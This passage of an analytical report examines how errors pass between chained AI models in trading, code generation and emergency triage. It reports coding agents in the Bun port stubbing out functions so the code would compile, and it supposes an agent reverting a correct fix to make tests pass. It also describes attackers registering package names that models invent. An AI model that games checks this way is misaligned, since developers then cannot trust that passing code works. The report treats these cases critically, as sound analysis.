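Despite its title, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) contains evidence that correlated behaviour by LLMs "does not need to be destabilizing". In its simulated market for a single asset, LLM traders gradually replaced "noise traders", whose orders are not based on the asset's value. As the share of LLM traders rose, the gap between the price and the asset's true value shrank steadily for all three model families. Models that traded more aggressively when they saw a mispricing brought the price closer to the true value.

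The result makes sense if the models are right about the value on average. Traders who all buy below $20 and sell above it will keep the price near $20, and the more alike they are, the better this works. But if they all read the growth rate in the dividend example as 4%, they will buy until the price approaches $25. If the misreadings were independent, some models would value the stock too high and others too low, and much of the error would cancel out in the price. It is also easy to do better than noise traders. It would be more useful to compare LLMs with the human analysts and fund managers they might replace, since people also copy one another.

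It is also far from certain that LLM traders will behave alike. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 LLMs in simulated asset markets and found that their behaviour varied widely. Some reproduced human results better than the standard economic assumption of rational expectations did. Markets with a mix of models could still fluctuate a great deal without any outside shock, and profitable agents could increase the volatility.

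Together, the simulations suggest that the number of different models in a market is a poor guide to its stability. The models' estimates of value, and whether they trade towards those estimates or follow recent price movements, seem to matter at least as much. None of the simulations can show how much trading would have to depend on LLMs before the effects became visible in real prices.

### What the bank rules cover

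US bank regulators issued guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, under which banks should consider dependencies among models. The new guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, and it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

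The guidance's definition of a model leaves another gap. It covers complex quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory, but excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. If a bank ran the chain in the debt case, the guidance would not cover the extraction or the recommendation, because they use generative AI. It also would not cover dividing debt by earnings, even if a spreadsheet did it, because that is simple arithmetic.

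The guidance would apply if the bank then used the ratio in a conventional statistical model, such as one that estimates the manufacturer's chance of default. It treats the quality of inputs as part of a model's risk, so a careful bank would ask where the debt figure came from. It also calls for "effective challenge", a critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough in the organisation to get changes made. A reviewer could therefore trace the debt figure back to the extraction model, but the guidance has no instructions for testing that model.

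Under SR 26-2, banks should use their own risk management and governance to choose suitable controls for tools outside its scope. Each bank therefore decides when a person must approve an LLM's output. Leung (2026) writes in a compliance blog post, *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7*, that the agencies will issue a separate request for information on AI model risk.

### Who loses, and how soon anyone notices

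How soon someone notices an error depends on which step it affects. If an order meant for Apple goes through for APLE, a hotel stock, the confirmation names the wrong company, and an attentive client could notice the same day. The firm can then sell the hotel shares and buy Apple. The mistake costs the trading fees, plus or minus the effect of any changes in the two share prices in the meantime, and the client and the firm can agree on what went wrong.

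An inflated valuation is much harder to notice, because advice often makes or loses money regardless of its quality. Suppose errors in a chain cost a client an average of two percentage points a year compared with the market, and chance gives the yearly difference a standard deviation of about ten points. After n years, the average difference has a standard error of 10/√n points. The two-point loss reaches twice that standard error only when n is 100, so the client would need about a century of results to be reasonably sure that something was wrong.

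A firm with many clients can detect errors sooner. If the luck of 100 portfolios were independent, one year of their results would provide as much evidence as 100 years from a single portfolio. But portfolios built by the same chain will probably hold many of the same shares, so they will provide less evidence than that. The firm would do better to check a sample of extracted figures against the filings, which doesn't require market results.

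The client usually bears the loss first, because the client owns the shares. Their contract with the firm and the law determine whether the firm has to compensate them. Proving the cause would require records of what each model received and produced. A private investor who acts on a chatbot's answer may have no adviser to claim against. If many firms sell at once, some of the loss falls on people who used no model but needed to sell that day.

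Neither study of actual tasks shows how much money clients have lost to these errors. Liu and Liu measured changes in a model's judgment, and Lau and colleagues measured the quality of files. Lau and colleagues do note that even small errors can jeopardise transactions worth billions of dollars. Before the parties sign, a banker can correct a hard-coded value in a minute, but afterwards the seller has little reason to return any overpayment.

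## Code generation

Developers can run a program before anyone relies on it, which an investment firm can't do with a recommendation. A faulty program may crash or fail a test. Software should therefore be one of the easier places to stop an error from passing between models, as long as at least one check isn't based on the faulty code.

A change to a program usually begins with a specification, which states what the change should do. A developer writes the code and then the tests, which are short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The developer submits both as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review. If the reviewers approve, the developer merges it into the shared code. The team then deploys the new version to users and monitors it for crashes and complaints, which often lead to the next change.

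### The steps that models now perform

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. These figures are self-reported and count lines of production code that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also estimated the share at 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experiments. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier claim of that size. The share of lines is a rough guide to dependence on AI, because one wrong line in a payment system can matter more than a thousand wrong lines in a script that runs once.

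*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a share similar to Anthropic's at a mid-sized software company, where an internal label marked about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored by April 2026.

Models also review and debug code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged. When an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the system. Claude traced the crashes to a debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours.

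*Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (Torun, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI models most of the work that follows a bug report. In this design, agents clarify the user's report, try to reproduce the bug and decide whether the report is valid. If it is, a model writes a fix and a developer checks it. A person would therefore approve every fix, but only for reports that a model had already judged valid.

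### A refund on day 30

In a hypothetical example, a shop's specification reads "customers can get a refund within 30 days of purchase". A coding model writes code that allows a refund only if fewer than 30 days have passed. A customer who buys a coat on 1 March and returns it on 31 March, exactly 30 days later, does not get a refund.

A second model receives the code and writes tests for it. Because the code's behaviour changes at 30 days, the model tests the days on either side, as a careful tester would.

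| Days since purchase | Result of the code | Result a test written from the code expects | Result a test written from the specification expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| 30 | Refusal | Refusal | Refund |
| 31 | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |

The three tests, which were written from the code, all pass. A third model reviews the pull request, finds that the tests all pass and run every line, and approves it. The shop's code, tests and review now agree, but they all depend on the first model's reading of one phrase.

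The test for day 30 is worse than no test, because it will fail if a developer later corrects the condition, and it will look as though the correction broke something. An agent instructed to make every test pass might even undo the correction.

A test written from the specification would have failed on day 30 and exposed the mistake before the merge. To write such a test, the second model needs the specification, much as the later stages in Bu and colleagues' pipeline needed the original problem. But the second model could also misread "within 30 days" in the same way, since models' errors are often correlated.

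The shop could prevent this by adding an example to the specification: a customer who buys on 1 March can still return the item on 31 March. Anyone can turn that sentence into a test without interpreting "within".

### Tests that preserve a fault

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often tests written from faulty code treat the fault as correct behaviour. They used 145 past pull requests from three open-source projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and injected 60,780 faults, which were small mechanical edits such as replacing one comparison sign with another. They tested only faults that the project's own tests had missed but that some other test could detect.

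A model then received the code from before the change, the faulty new version and the differences between them. It had up to six turns to write a passing test that covered the changed lines. The researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code.

Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions, like a refund test that tries only day 10 and day 45.

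This result is partly inevitable because test-writing tools typically accept a test only if it passes on the existing code, so they reject tests that expose faults in that code. Charoosaei and colleagues found fault-revealing tests only by keeping failed attempts that existing tools would discard. A tool could instead show its failed tests to a developer, but only some would reveal real faults, and many would simply be wrong.

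After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code. The researchers also simulated a history in which faults entered the same codebase one after another. In SciPy, 20 of an average of 23 faults still had a test enforcing them at the end. The projects' own tests detected only 14% to 30% of the accumulated faults, partly because the researchers had chosen faults that those tests initially missed.

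The model in this experiment was not told what the change was for. Agents in practice often are, so the rates apply best to chains like the shop's, where the test writer sees only code. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) cites similar evidence that models write substantially fewer tests that expose a bug when shown the buggy code than when shown the correct version.

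In one example from *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), a model did better when it also received a written description of the function, even though a model had produced that description from the buggy code. This may work because buggy code often still shows what it was meant to do. For example, a function named "refund_within_30_days" indicates the intended rule even if its code breaks that rule.

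Model-written tests can also be very good at finding faults. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), they detected 20 of 29 real bugs in Python projects (69%), while the existing human-written tests detected five (17.2%). However, the comparison favours the models. Their tests were of the kind written around the time a developer fixes a bug, when much more is known about the fault, while the human tests were general-purpose. Bugs that reach a project's history are also disproportionately those that its tests had missed. The result suggests that a model with the right context can write a useful test, but it doesn't contradict the finding about models that see only the faulty code.

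### How many bugs a model reviewer finds

Current review agents can do considerably better than the third model in the refund example, which approved the change because the tests passed. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested review agents on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects and 800 from one large company. Each pull request had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The agents could explore the surrounding code, and nobody told them there was a bug. An agent succeeded if one of its top five comments identified the known bug.

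On the open-source projects, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, had found 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards. The second result is more impressive because those bugs had already got past the projects' own checks.

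The models performed up to 25.5% worse on the company's private code than on the open-source code. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to bugs that a reviewer can't recognise without knowing the wider project. Another possible reason is that the models saw some of the open-source bugs and their corrections in training, since both are public.

The test measures only how many known bugs an agent finds, so an agent could score well while raising many false alarms, which would waste developers' time. Much of the code also predates coding agents, so the 71.9% doesn't measure how well a model finds the mistakes of a similar model. It could find a smaller share of those mistakes if the two models tend to misread specifications in the same way.

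The agents' working habits suggest how they could miss the refund error. They mostly read and searched the code and seldom ran it. Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Some agents also believed misleading comments or descriptions of the change, as the reviewing agent in Huang and colleagues' study did. Instructions that encouraged more exploration improved detection by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by only 10%. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7%, at more than five times the cost.

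Anthropic reports a lower rate for its own reviewer. In a retrospective test, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had escaped every earlier check, so they were probably harder to catch than average. A third is still a large share, but Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate, and the reviewer would have prevented those incidents only if someone had acted on its comments.

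LLM-generated reviews don't necessarily help people find more of the serious problems in code. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received such reviews found more of the minor issues but no more of the severe ones, and saved no time.

### Packages that do not exist

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made code that developers download from public registries. A model can write code that requires a package nobody has published. This usually does little harm, because the installation fails and the developer sees the error at once.

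Anyone can publish to the package registries, so an outsider who learns which names models tend to invent can publish malicious code under one of them. An installation that would have failed then succeeds, because the installer finds a package with that name. The tests may also pass if the package does roughly what the code needs, and a reviewing model may find the name plausible for the same reason that the coding model invented it.

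In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models name software packages that don't exist. They generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models and checked whether the packages were real. On average, the share of invented packages was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models. The study found 205,474 different invented names. When the researchers repeated a sample of the prompts that had produced such names ten times each, 43% of the names came back every time. An attacker could therefore find names to exploit by asking a model the same questions as its users.

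Those models are now old, and an agent that can search a registry should invent fewer package names. But once someone registers an invented name, the search will find that package, and the agent may take its existence as confirmation that the name was right. A company can avoid relying on the search by letting agents install only packages that its own staff have approved.

### Twice as many changes, about the same share of reverts

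Experiments with planted faults and invented names can't show how often errors reach users. A study by He and colleagues comes closer because it uses a company's records. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

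The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Not all of that increase was due to AI. The researchers compared developers with their colleagues in the same month, and their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. They warn that its exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

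Yet the usual signs of problems barely changed. Developers merged 85% of pull requests at the end, compared with 91% before, which the researchers treat as roughly flat. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. If the new code had often failed in obvious ways, that share should have risen, especially with fewer people reading the code. The typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the number of reverts per line of code probably fell.

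Even if the error rate stays flat, the number of errors can grow because there are many more changes. The researchers estimate that at the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold.

A revert also requires someone to notice the fault and decide that undoing the whole change is best. Nobody would revert the refund code while its tests pass and the website keeps running. When a customer complains, a developer would probably correct the one comparison in a new pull request, which counts as a bug fix and leaves the revert rate unchanged. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. He et al. can't tell whether these fixes corrected old faults or new ones.

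The researchers tested whether AI-authored changes needed more repairs. Within a week of merging one, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so these developers may just have been busier. The test would miss fixes made by colleagues or made months later.

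In the study, AI-authored pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely than human-authored ones to be reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. This figure doesn't measure how often other developers undid AI-authored changes compared with human ones.

The study is therefore fairly good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse at a company that was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use. It is much weaker evidence about faults that cause no obvious failure, which are the most likely to pass from a coding model through testing and reviewing models.

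### Which checks were independent in the Bun port

The most favourable case so far is the port of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to 64 agents at a time translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, for about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. His account is detailed but not disinterested, since Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

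The agents worked in a loop. One translated a file, at least two others looked for faults in the translation, and another applied their corrections. All of them were Claude, and they followed the same guide, which Claude had written after about three hours of discussion with Sumner. A mistake in the guide could have spread to all 1,448 files. Sumner read the guide and tried the process on three files before he started the rest.

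Several checks did not depend on the agents' judgement:

| Check | Why it was independent | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bun's existing tests | They predated the Rust code and were in a third language, TypeScript | Behaviour that no test covered |
| The Rust compiler | It applies fixed rules and rejects many memory errors | Code that is valid but does the wrong thing |
| The original Zig program | It showed the correct behaviour for every file | Lines that look alike in both languages but behave differently |
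| Sumner | He compared many files by hand and checked that the tests really ran | Faults in code he did not read |

The existing tests probably mattered most, because nobody had derived them from the new code. There were about 60,000, with more than a million separate comparisons. If the coding agent had misread a rule, as in the refund example, a test based on the old behaviour could have failed. Sumner merged the port only after every test had passed on all six platforms.

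When Sumner asked for all the parts to compile, some agents replaced the difficult functions with empty ones. An engineer had to notice this fault in the process, because empty functions compile just as correct ones do. Sumner changed the instructions for the reviewers, and the problem stopped within hours.

The reviewing agents were useful too, even though they used the same model as the agents that wrote the code. In one case, the new code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer found that it would have released a block of memory while another part of the program was still using it. The reviewers saw the proposed change without the reasoning behind it and had instructions to assume that the change was wrong. In Song's experiment, a new session alone brought little benefit, so the instruction may have helped more than withholding the reasoning.

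Outside evidence shows that the port is widely used. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. This finding does not show how many faults the port contains.

A port is also unusually easy to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do in nearly every case. When a shop adds a refund rule for the first time, there is no earlier version to compare it with, so someone has to write down the correct results.

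### Faults with a confirmed cause

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and failed after it. All now have fixes. They are some of the best-documented faults in AI-written code because he publishes the lines responsible for several of them.

In one case, the Zig program added a file to a list inside an "assert" statement, which checks that something is true. Zig runs such statements in every version of the program. The agents chose a Rust statement that looks almost the same, but the compiler removes it from the version that users receive. In that version, the file was never added to the list, which broke a feature that reloads web pages during development in some projects. Developers who ran the debugging version saw nothing wrong.

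Another fault was a failed handoff. An agent set the size of a storage block to 64 as a temporary value and left a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real one. No later phase did, although the comment contained the information needed to catch the error. This reduced the number of file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed.

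Establishing that AI-written code caused a particular outage is much harder. Anthropic, for example, describes the bugs behind the claude.ai incidents as mistakes that its engineers had missed, and does not say that Claude wrote them.

An outage at a company with a high share of AI-written code is also weak evidence. If a model writes 80% of a company's code and its lines fail as often as human ones, about 80% of the outages caused by faulty code will involve the model's lines. To confirm a cause, investigators need to identify the faulty change and who or what wrote it. To conclude that AI made outages more likely, they also need to know how often comparable human code fails. A press report that gives only the date of the outage and the company's enthusiasm for AI doesn't include this information.

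### What reverting leaves in place

Some code faults stay hidden much longer than others. A missing package stops the installation in seconds. The limit on file names went unnoticed until someone had a large enough project. The refund error could last for months, because each affected customer sees only one refusal and may assume the shop counted correctly.

A customer complaint might not get the error fixed. Suppose the shop uses agents to sort its bug reports, as in the design by Torun and colleagues. A customer writes that the website refused a refund on day 30. The agent looks at the code and finds the test that failed to catch the error. Because that test passes only if the website refuses a refund on day 30, the agent closes the report as invalid.

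Customers bear this loss first. If two customers a day each lose a $60 refund and the error lasts 180 days, 360 customers lose $21,600 in total. The shop may have to repay them once it finds out. Whether it can recover the money from its software supplier depends on the contract between them. A malicious package can also cause losses for people who have never heard of the company that installed it, if their data was on its servers.

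Developers can correct the refund code by changing one character, or revert it about as quickly, but neither gives anyone their money back. They also have to find the test that fails when the error is corrected, and any other code that depends on the error, such as a program that sends returned goods back to the warehouse on day 30. After removing a malicious package, they have to replace every password and key it could have read, because it may already have sent them out.

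The shop can repay the customers it refused if it recorded their requests. But if the website hid the refund button on day 30, there were no requests to record. The sales records would show who had bought something 30 days earlier, but not who had wanted to return it.

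## Medical triage

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care, so that staff see the sickest first. As in the refund code, an error can put one case on the wrong side of a cutoff, but here the patient may get worse while waiting.

Many emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale with five levels. Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, describe them roughly as follows:

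| ESI level | Patient |
|---|---|
| 1 | Needs an immediate life-saving intervention |
| 2 | Is in a high-risk situation, for example with severe distress or confusion |
| 3 | Is stable and will need two or more resources, such as blood tests and a scan |
| 4 | Is stable and will need one resource |
| 5 | Is stable and will need none |

Other triage scales set target waiting times. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) used Hong Kong's scale, whose five categories have target times to treatment of 0, 10, 30, 120 and 180 minutes. A patient who belongs in category 2 but is assigned to category 4 may wait two hours instead of ten minutes.

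Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than the case warrants, and over-triage means rating the patient as more urgent. Under-triage is usually worse because it can delay life-saving treatment, so a good triage nurse will often choose the higher level when in doubt. If under-triage does k times as much harm as over-triage, the higher level is the better choice whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1/(k + 1). With k = 20, a figure chosen only for illustration, the threshold is just under 5%. A triage system can therefore over-triage many patients and still make sensible decisions.

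Over-triage also does harm when a department is crowded. If one doctor spends 15 minutes with each patient, even a correctly rated patient waits an extra hour when four others are wrongly placed ahead.

### Three jobs called triage

People already use AI to decide whether they need a doctor. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Just before the launch, about 40 million people were using ordinary ChatGPT for health questions, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* describes the dedicated space for medical records that OpenAI announced in July 2026. Health services also offer such tools. Global News' *‘Is this symptom normal?’* reports that New Brunswick patients with a virtual care app can ask a conversational AI about cardiac, surgical and maternity care.

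In England, patients sent 8.3 million online consultation requests in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier. Online consultation systems increasingly use AI to route patients before a clinician is involved, according to *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026).

LLMs are mostly still at the testing stage in emergency departments. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that some emergency rooms are starting to try chatbots that help decide whom to see first. But most of the published evidence comes from researchers who gave models old records or invented cases, so the answers did not affect anyone's care.

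For years, hospitals have used software that checks scans for signs of a stroke or a bleed in the brain and moves suspicious ones up the radiologist's list. These programs are usually image classifiers, not LLMs. A radiologist still reads every scan, so if the software misses a bleed, the radiologist reads that scan later. When a chatbot tells someone to stay at home, no clinician reviews that advice.

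### The ChatGPT Health study

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) is the best-known test of advice to the public. The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as laboratory results. They tested each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to care, and whether someone else had commented on the symptoms. This produced 960 responses.

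For each vignette, ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately. Three physicians had used clinical guidelines to set the correct answers. For half of the vignettes, which the paper labels "edge cases", the physicians accepted two adjacent answers.

In the clear cases, the tool under-triaged patients in 51.6% of its responses to emergencies, always choosing the 24-to-48-hour option. It over-triaged patients in 64.8% of its responses for those who could have stayed at home, but never sent them to the emergency department.

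The first figure rests on only four vignettes, which cover two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone who lacks insulin). The tool made errors in 33 of 64 responses, with 28 of 32 wrong for asthma and 5 of 32 wrong for ketoacidosis. It made no such errors in a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta.

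The explanations are more informative than the rate because they show that the tool diagnosed the problem correctly but underestimated its urgency. In the asthma case, it noticed that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised and called this an early sign of poor ventilation, but argued that it didn't prove respiratory failure. In the diabetes case, it recognised "early" or "mild" ketoacidosis but still advised against going to hospital at once.

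Good results in diagnosis are weak evidence that a model will triage well, because it can name a disease correctly and still misjudge how long the patient can wait. In a study reported in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), an OpenAI model got the diagnosis right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

### A friend's opinion

Only one of the eight hypotheses that Ramaswamy and colleagues set out to test produced a significant result. In edge cases, the recommendation changed more often with a remark from someone else (32 of 240 responses) than without one (8 of 240; odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

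That ratio makes the effect sound larger than it was. The share rose fourfold, from 3.3% to 13.3%, and the odds calculated directly from the counts rose about 4.5-fold. The higher figure comes from a statistical model that compares responses within the same vignette. The method is legitimate, but a patient can't use its result to judge how often a remark will matter.

The abstract attributes the shift to family or friends who played the symptoms down. But according to the methods section, the remarks included false alarms as well as false reassurance (such as "My friend said it's nothing serious"). Of the 40 changed responses, eight of which involved no remark, 21 became less urgent. Of the 32 with a remark, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians accepted. In the clear cases, the remarks had no significant effect.

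Like a friend's opinion, an upstream model's opinion arrives alongside facts about the patient's body but isn't one of them. But Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't test remarks from software, and a model might give more weight to a note headed "automated assessment: low risk" than to a friend's opinion. Experiments by Xie and colleagues on false claims with apparent authority suggest that it could.

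### OpenAI's reply and a re-test

OpenAI welcomed the research but argued that the tool is meant for conversations in which users add details, not for a single message, DHInsights reports. The company also said that it continually updates the model, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks*, and that the tool's availability was still limited, according to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*.

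The objection about updates is reasonable. The researchers collected the tool's responses between 9 and 11 January, when it ran on a small model, GPT-5-mini. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* that by June, OpenAI was claiming that its free default model matched its frontier models on the company's own health tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues respond to the objection about conversations by arguing that real users leave out symptoms, so clean written cases should be easier than real ones. That may be true of a single message, but a chatbot that asks good questions could find out what the user left out, and the study's instructions forced the tool to answer without asking.

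Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, which wasn't available in their region, and they left out the variations in race, sex, barriers and remarks. On the four emergency vignettes, the models' under-triage rate depended heavily on the form of the question and the answer:

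| Question and answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer as a letter | 16.7% |
| Patient's own style, answer as a letter | 20.8% |
| Original wording without the answer format, answer in prose | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style, answer in prose | 50.0% |

Two more LLMs assigned each prose answer to a category. For the ketoacidosis message with symptoms only, a typical answer told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The LLM judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often recorded this as 24-to-48-hour care. When the models had to answer the same message by choosing a letter, they chose the emergency department all 12 times.

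Letter answers were not always better than prose answers. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro an asthma case that LLMs had written under a physician's direction. The model chose the letter for emergency care in none of 25 runs but recommended emergency care in prose in all 25.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also question one of the answers counted as correct. A clinician who audited their results disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department immediately. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay such cases, and their three physicians agreed closely with one another. One auditor's disagreement with three physicians can't settle the question, but most of the 52% depends on the answer. The evidence that ChatGPT Health sometimes recognised ketoacidosis and still underrated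 its urgency remains fairly solid.

### Why the published rates differ so much

Some of the largest tests use records of real patients. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven LLMs the notes on 39,375 visits to a Greek emergency department and compared their ESI levels with those of the physicians on duty. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. DeepSeek agreed most with the physicians, at 0.467, and GPT-5 Instant agreed least, at 0.176. All seven models rated patients as more urgent, on average, than the physicians did.

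Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed tests of triage tools on real patients in primary care and found only four that met their criteria. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%. No study reported a serious adverse event that it attributed to the tool, but the review's table lists adverse events as "not assessed" in all four, so the lack of reports is not evidence that the tools caused no harm. The tools followed fixed rules or decision trees, and none used machine learning, including LLMs.

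It would be a mistake to conclude from 52% and 17.2% that ChatGPT Health is three times as dangerous as an old symptom checker:

| Evaluation | Cases | Source of the right answer | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Written vignettes | Three physicians using guidelines | Responses to four emergencies |
| Nedos and colleagues | Real emergency visits | The physician on duty | Agreement on all five levels |
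| Alamoudi and colleagues | Real patients, mostly in primary care | Usually a nurse or physician | Under-triage among all patients, of whom few had emergencies |

The choice of denominator alone can account for much of the gap. Ramaswamy and colleagues also give under-triage rates by race, 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of errors behind these rates suggests that they cover the urgent and emergency vignettes together. If so, the tool under-triaged in about 35 of 224 responses, or 16%, compared with 52% when only the emergency cases are counted.

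The rates also depend on how each study defined an error. The Finnish study with the 17.2% rate classed 97.6% of its triage decisions as safe, because most of the under-triaged patients still got advice that the researchers considered safe. The study with the 2% rate counted only missed urgent cases that could have led to harm.

The labels used to score models also differ in quality. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested LLMs on three collections of cases. With a plain instruction, accuracy was 78.7% on teaching cases from the ESI handbook but 56.8% on records from an American hospital. The handbook cases are complete and carefully labelled. The hospital's labels are nurses' first assessments, some of which are wrong, so a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer.

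### From an intake chatbot to a place in the queue

All these tests score the answer of a single model or tool, but a hospital could connect several models. A chatbot would ask arriving patients about their symptoms, a second model would condense the conversation into a short note, a third would assign an ESI level from the note, and a program would order the queue by level.

Each handoff can lose different information. The chatbot may not ask about the warning sign, or the summary may leave it out. The scoring model may read a conditional statement as unconditional, as the judges in the re-test did. For example, if the chatbot concludes "see someone today, or immediately if ketones are high" and nobody measures the ketones, the queue receives only "today". The final step reads its input correctly but turns an error about one patient into a delay for others.

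Wong and Wong built a similar chain that starts from a nurse's note instead of a chatbot. DeepSeek-V3 summarised the note, selected up to two sections of the triage guidelines and predicted which specialty would treat the patient. The system then looked up similar past patients in that specialty and age group, and the model used all this material to choose a triage category. On 236 past cases, the chain agreed with expert nurses 80.2% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the same model without the guidelines and similar patients. Under-triage was rare either way, at 1.3% and 1.7%, but over-triage fell from 28.8% to 12.7%.

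This is good evidence that a chain can improve triage when its steps bring in new information. The design's weak point is the predicted specialty, because the system searches only among patients who match it. If the model assigns a patient whose heart attack causes shoulder pain to orthopaedics, the system will retrieve cases of people with sore shoulders. The final step could still catch the error because it also uses the guidelines and the patient's own presentation, but this safeguard is limited because DeepSeek-V3 performs every step and also chose the guideline sections.

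In a chain, each output must also be usable by the next program. Nedos and colleagues had to exclude between 2.1% and 9.6% of each model's responses because they were in the wrong format or named a clinic that didn't exist. DeepSeek had the most exclusions, although it agreed best with the physicians on the remaining cases. A hospital that received an unusable response would still have to triage the patient.

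### What happens when a detail is missing or added

The simulation by Albalawi and colleagues gives some idea of how much a summary could increase under-triage by leaving things out. GPT-5.2 rated 1,000 simulated patients, once from measurements and the main complaint alone and once with a conversation between nurse and patient as well. Adding the conversation cut under-triage by 79.7%, so under-triage was about five times as common without it.

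The real effect is probably smaller. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, and its instructions included each patient's correct ESI level and told it to keep the urgency implicit in the text. The conversations may therefore have contained hints about the answer that a real patient wouldn't provide. If so, one model's output influenced another's here too, but the information it passed on was correct.

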